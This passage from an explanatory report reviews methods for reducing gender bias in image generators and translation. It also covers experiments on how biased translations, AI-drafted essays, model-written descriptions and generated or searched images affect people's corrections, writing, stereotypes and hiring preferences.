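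Fu and colleagues also tried prompts that imply a man, such as "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Adding a gender to each prompt produced some images of women, the kind of mistake Gemini made. FairImagen still produced mostly images of men, and Fu and colleagues credit it with preserving the meaning of the prompt.

Another possible explanation is that FairImagen's push is too weak to overcome a very strong association, whether or not the association is justified. FairImagen has no information about which defaults come from history and which from stereotype. If a generator associates mechanics with men as strongly as it does popes, the method may leave images of both mostly male.

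### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. Fu and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues that uses a *distributional alignment loss*, a training penalty based on the mix of people across many pictures rather than on any single picture.

For example, a model being trained with this type of penalty might draw 10 engineers, and a classifier might label nine as men and one as a woman. If the target is an equal split, the training procedure picks four of the men, preferably those whose pictures need the least change, and adjusts the weights so that the same prompt and starting noise produce women. It repeats this for many jobs. Other terms in the penalty can discourage unrelated changes, such as a new background or a loss of sharpness.

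After fine-tuning, the model needs no special prompt from the user and no intervention while it generates an image. Fu and colleagues, comparing approaches, rate fine-tuning as strong at reducing bias and good at following prompts, but expensive. It also requires access to the weights, so only the developer can apply it to a closed model like Gemini. If the classifier used in fine-tuning mislabels people, the model learns those mistakes too.

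Kim and colleagues found that a correction in the weights can also drift from its target when a user changes the guidance scale. If the training penalises any departure from an equal split between men and women, the model may learn to draw medieval popes as women unless the training includes examples where an equal split would be wrong.

Developers have also changed the models themselves by changing the training data, and safety measures applied to that data can have side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* post explains that the company removed explicit images before training. Models trained on the filtered images sometimes generated more men and fewer women than models trained on the original set, so OpenAI added a correction. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on specific ones, partly because the broad filters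 had removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

These changes undo an imbalance that filtering created, but they don't remove the stereotypes in the original images. For 4o image generation, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, which could address those stereotypes too. In the later system cards, OpenAI doesn't report whether this worked.

### Retests by other researchers

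Most of the independent tests of these methods come from researchers promoting a rival method. Fu and colleagues retested SDID, TBIE, ITI-GEN and FairQueue, which other groups had developed. SDID performed fairly well. FairQueue produced the best-looking pictures of the four but hardly changed the gender balance. When it was used to correct race as well, its gender score fell to 0.057, below the unmodified model's 0.163.

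Zhao and colleagues found a more serious failure when they retested DeAR, a method for removing bias from encodings, on SDXL. DeAR had modestly reduced gender differences when they used it for classifying photographs, but in SDXL it raised the more common gender's share from 83% to almost 100%. It also caused errors when prompts specified a gender. SDXL drew the wrong gender in about 89% of pictures for one gender and almost none for the other, so it was drawing nearly everyone as the same gender.

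Researchers who compare older methods with their own have a reason to make the older ones look weak, and may know less about how to set them up. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning every method on the same 20 occupations and testing on 100 others. The results for FairImagen and for Zhao and colleagues' method come from the teams that built them, so they still need a similar check by other researchers. Instructions in the prompt have been better tested independently, since Raza and colleagues tried them on models from five developers, though with very few pictures.

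### Pictures of several people

The trials mainly tested pictures of one person. Raza and colleagues' longer prompt asked for a single person, and Zhao and colleagues used "a person who works as" followed by the job. Only OpenAI reported separate figures for pictures of groups.

In those figures, every group prompt produced both genders at least once in 20 pictures. This test is easy to pass, because 20 pictures of three people show 60 people. Even if each person had only a 5% chance of being a woman, about 95% of such sets would include at least one woman. The entropy of 0.95 is much stronger evidence of balance, since it corresponds to a split of about 63:37.

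Images can show equal numbers of men and women and still reflect a stereotype. If a user asks for a surgeon, an anaesthetist and two nurses, every picture could show two men and two women, with the men as the doctors. OpenAI's measures would not detect this. A useful test would have to record the gender of the person in each role.

The remedies are also harder to apply to groups. Adding "female" to the end of that prompt doesn't specify which of the four people should be a woman. FairImagen adds its random push to a single summary of the whole prompt, so it would probably move everyone in the same direction, much as Microsoft's translation rewriter gives everyone in a sentence the same gender. A system could instead identify each person in the prompt and choose their genders separately, as Apple's translation method does, but it would also have to make sure the generator gave each gender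 to the right person.

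## Studies of the people affected

A skewed translation, letter or picture can harm people by, for example, taking time to correct, making an employer think less of the person it describes, or strengthening stereotypes among those who see it. Researchers have studied these effects much less than the output itself. *What the Harm?* includes a review of 105 papers on gender in machine translation, covering work up to April 2024. Only 24 of them involved people in assessing bias, and in 18 of those, people evaluated the output rather than reporting how it affected them.

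### The cost of correcting a translation

The same paper describes an experiment in which 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came in sets of 250 from Wikipedia biographies and recorded talks, and each had at least one word whose form depends on a person's gender. Participants made only essential corrections. Different people produced the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence, so familiarity couldn't make the later version quicker.

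| 250 sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English states the gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, talks, gender open | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
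| German, biographies, gender open | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 35 seconds per sentence and the masculine ones took 16. The feminine versions needed about 3.2 times as much editing, although the figure in the paper's summary is four times. Even when the English stated the person's gender, the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students corrected little except the gendered words, so they were faster than the professionals and had a wider relative gap between the feminine and masculine versions.

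The time ratio is probably too high, because the researchers counted sentences that needed no correction as taking no time, even though a translator still has to read them. If checking an unchanged sentence takes ten seconds, the masculine total rises by about 31 minutes and the feminine total by 5, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. The extra work would also be smaller in texts that mention few people. For Spanish, participants saw only one translation of each sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how much time Google's paired translations might save.

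The researchers then estimated the cost of the extra work for the three Italian sets that professionals corrected. Under a pricing scheme based on the amount of editing, a client would pay €202.63 for an average set in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine, or 14% more. The rate rises when the editing score passes 10, and the feminine versions averaged 10.92, so slightly less editing would have made the prices equal. Under a flat rate per word, the client pays the same for both versions and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

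Automatic scores were poor at predicting this effort. For each sentence, the researchers compared the gap between its feminine and masculine BLEU scores with the gap in people's effort. The correlation was −0.19 for editing and −0.18 for time, so the BLEU gap accounted for less than 4% of the variation between sentences. COMET scores were even poorer predictors. The experiment used only one translation system, so it can't show whether a system with a better bias score would save its users time overall. But the weak correlations are a reason for caution about remedies that researchers have tested only with such scores. Apple's method nearly closed the BLEU gap in Spanish, for example, but it might not reduce the extra correction time by as much.

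Everyone in the experiment could read the translation and knew which gender it should use. A woman who translates her biography into a language she can't read may spend no time correcting it and send out a text that describes her as a man. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens or what harm it does her.

### From a chatbot's draft to the writer's own text

Gendered wording in a generated letter can hurt a candidate only if the referee leaves it in, it influences the reader's impression, and that impression affects the decision. The experiments on generated letters measured only the wording, but experiments with other kinds of text have tested the later steps.

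*Contaminated Collaboration*, from June 2026, concerns the writer. The researchers asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student, based on a short biography. Some biographies were about a man and others about a woman, with only the name and pronouns changed. One group wrote without AI, another used Llama 3.3 70B with a neutral prompt, and a third used the same model with a hidden prompt that told it to favour gender-stereotyped careers. The researchers also had the model write 800 essays by itself with each prompt. They measured the share of agentic sentences with Wan and Chang's classifier:

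| Share of agentic sentences | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral prompt | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Model alone, biased prompt | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Students with the neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Students with the biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

Much of the model's bias carried over into the students' essays. Essays about women were significantly less agentic when students used the biased model than when they used the neutral model or no AI, while essays about men hardly changed. Students who used the biased model recommended a job that matched the gender stereotype in 71% of essays, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral model. None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

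The evidence that the biased model widened the gap between men and women is less certain, because students who wrote without AI already had a gap of 0.117. The gap was 0.125 larger among students who used the biased model, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.14, with about 20 essays per group. The difference between the biased and neutral models is much clearer. The researchers also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce students' own stereotyping, but the differences between students who used one and those who wrote without AI are small enough to be chance.

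The bias in this experiment was deliberate and extreme. With the neutral prompt, the model's essays about men and women were almost equally agentic, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would have the same effect. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues, in which neither an assistant for German peer reviews nor the students' reviews showed measurable gender bias. Together, the experiments suggest that writers can pass on a bias if the assistant has one. A referee who knows the candidate might resist the bias more than a student writing about a stranger.

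### How descriptions affect readers

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested how much a description changes people's impressions of a stranger. The 782 participants looked at photographs of young white men and women and picked the character traits that seemed to fit each person. They did this for 24 faces without help, then for 24 new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI's analysis of the photograph.

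In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the recommendations, which were descriptions of about 30 words. The researchers chose three traits for each description, using earlier ratings of how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. Some participants saw descriptions that fit the stereotypes, some saw descriptions that reversed them, and others saw neutral ones.

Without help, participants chose more stereotypically masculine traits for men and more feminine ones for women. Stereotyped descriptions widened this difference, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it. When GPT-3.5 had to use the chosen traits word for word, the difference in participants' choices was about half that in the stereotyped descriptions. Neutral descriptions removed the participants' bias in that experiment, but not in the next one, where the wording was left to GPT-3.5.

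This is causal evidence that model-written descriptions can change how people judge men and women, but the task made participants easy to influence. Apart from the description, they had only a face to judge from, whereas a selection panel also has a CV and often an interview. The traits behind each description were among the nine that participants could choose from, so some may have just followed the advice. The researchers also made the descriptions as stereotyped as they could, whereas the gap in ChatGPT's 2023 letters was small and the 2025 test of GPT-5 found no consistent gap.

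In the first three experiments, participants followed recommendations of masculine traits for women as often as recommendations of feminine traits, but they were more reluctant to accept feminine traits for men. The result for women is encouraging for those who need a letter for a leadership job. Readers may believe a letter that calls Emily decisive, although that doesn't mean they would choose her for the job.

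In the experiments covered earlier, no selection panel judged candidates from the generated letters. The harm to candidates is therefore inferred from the wording, and the same wording may help or hurt depending on the job. Praise for warmth, for example, could hurt an applicant for chief executive but help an applicant for a nursing post.

### Pictures and beliefs about jobs

The best evidence on how long the effects of pictures last comes from image search, not image generators. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 423 people in the United States who used Google in March 2022. One group searched for pictures of 22 jobs and another for descriptions of jobs in news articles. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with a job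 on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

People who searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than either other group's. If the ratings were gender shares, this would be a shift of 3 percentage points, such as from 65% men to 68%. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who read text and −0.62 among those who searched for pictures. A stronger association isn't necessarily less accurate, since some jobs are held mostly by one gender.

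Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and 0.05 higher than the text group, but the difference from the text group was not statistically significant. Three days later, only the picture group still showed more implicit bias than the control group. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from this test, but Guilbeault and colleagues call its results suggestive because the scores varied more between their studies than the direct ratings did.

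*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar experiment with generated pictures. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. A control group saw abstract patterns instead.

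The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in the control group it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The main analysis doesn't separate gender from race, but adding the published figures for the three women does:

| Choices that went to women | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 50.8% | 52.2% |

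Women's share was about 6 percentage points lower than in the control group. These totals are given without a margin of error, but they suggest that most of the shift towards white men was away from women. Participants may also have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, because the question and the pictures concerned the same job. The researchers reproduced the result in a follow-up experiment but leave open whether the effect lasts.

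A larger set of experiments found no such increase in bias. Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (2025), had 1,881 people use a simulated image generator that showed pictures made by Stable Diffusion XL. Participants saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs, and the researchers controlled the mix of men and women. Participants then took an implicit association test on the stereotype that men are brilliant.

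In the first study, people who saw only stereotyped pictures scored 0.18, compared with 0.20 for people who saw only objects such as books and phones. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Counter-stereotyped pictures, such as female physicists and male nurses, lowered the score to 0.10. An equal mix of men and women had no significant effect, and no mix changed the stereotypes people openly endorsed.

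Counter-stereotyped pictures did not consistently reduce bias. Compared with the group that saw objects, people who saw these pictures were less biased by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study and 0.13 in the second, but slightly more biased in the third. Pooling the three comparisons gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. A developer can't assume that showing more female physicists will make users less biased.

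*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports an experiment in which seeing a diverse set of generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, and seeing a less diverse set increased them. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that labels alone would protect viewers.

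The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. In the financial-manager experiment, participants answered questions about the job they had just seen, while Sim and colleagues tested a broad association between men and intelligence that people learn over many years. A few minutes of looking at pictures could plausibly change an answer about one job without changing that association. Sim and colleagues did find that more frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but this is only a correlation. The pictures may have influenced the users, or people with those views may be more likely to use such tools.

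In their third study, Sim and colleagues also asked people what they wanted image generators to show. About 44% preferred the actual shares of women and men in each job, 32% preferred equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Another 4% preferred more women than men if this helped to reduce inequality, even if it didn't match society, and 1% chose exaggerated differences. Most men preferred the actual shares, whichever pictures they had seen. Women who had seen only objects chose the actual shares most often, but those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotyped pictures more often chose equal numbers.

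### From beliefs to hiring

In experiments, image search results have also affected hiring preferences. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) in which people who saw more stereotyped image search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a similar result for age. Online pictures and videos show women as younger than men across occupations, although the US workforce has no such systematic difference. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for pictures of jobs strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

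These experiments tested how pictures affect choices about hypothetical applicants, and they used search results instead of generated pictures. To show that image generators keep women from getting jobs, researchers would also need to know how often employers see generated pictures and whether the effect lasts until those employers make a real hiring decision.

When a company uses a language model to assess applicants, the model's bias can affect them without first influencing a human reader's beliefs. The same study on age found that ChatGPT assumed women were younger and less experienced when it wrote and evaluated résumés, and that it rated older male applicants more highly. An employer who ranked applicants by those ratings could disadvantage older women, but the study didn't measure employers' decisions.
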